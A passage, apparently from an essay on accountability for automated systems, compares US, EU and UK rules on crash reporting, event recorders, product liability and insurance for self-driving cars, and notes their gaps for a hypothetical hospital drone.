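Current rules for automated vehicles require only parts of this record. In the United States, NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting, as amended in June 2025, covers crashes in which an automated system was active at any point in the previous 30 seconds. Companies have to report the serious ones within five days, but they don't have to report a car that drives blindly through fog without crashing. The reports describe the crash and the conditions, but the order doesn't require a list of alternatives or estimated error rates.

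In the European Union, cars approved under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, need a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency or minimal-risk manoeuvre. The recorder captures some harmless events that the American order misses. But it logs mainly times and brief reasons, so an investigator could learn that the car prompted the driver to take over, but not how well its sensors were working.

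The EU's new product liability directive gives manufacturers another reason to keep good records. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does more to prevent a moral crumple zone. It makes an authorised company answerable for how a self-driving car drives, and generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for it. Companies can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information. Special inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. In 2025 the government was planning to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Much of the detail about data was left to later regulations.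 Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to wait until fault is decided.

These rules for cars don't cover the hospital drone. An American operator of a small drone must report an accident within ten days if it causes a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. That rule wouldn't cover the 978 harmless landings on a grey blur, so the hospital would have to require records of them in its contract with the manufacturer.
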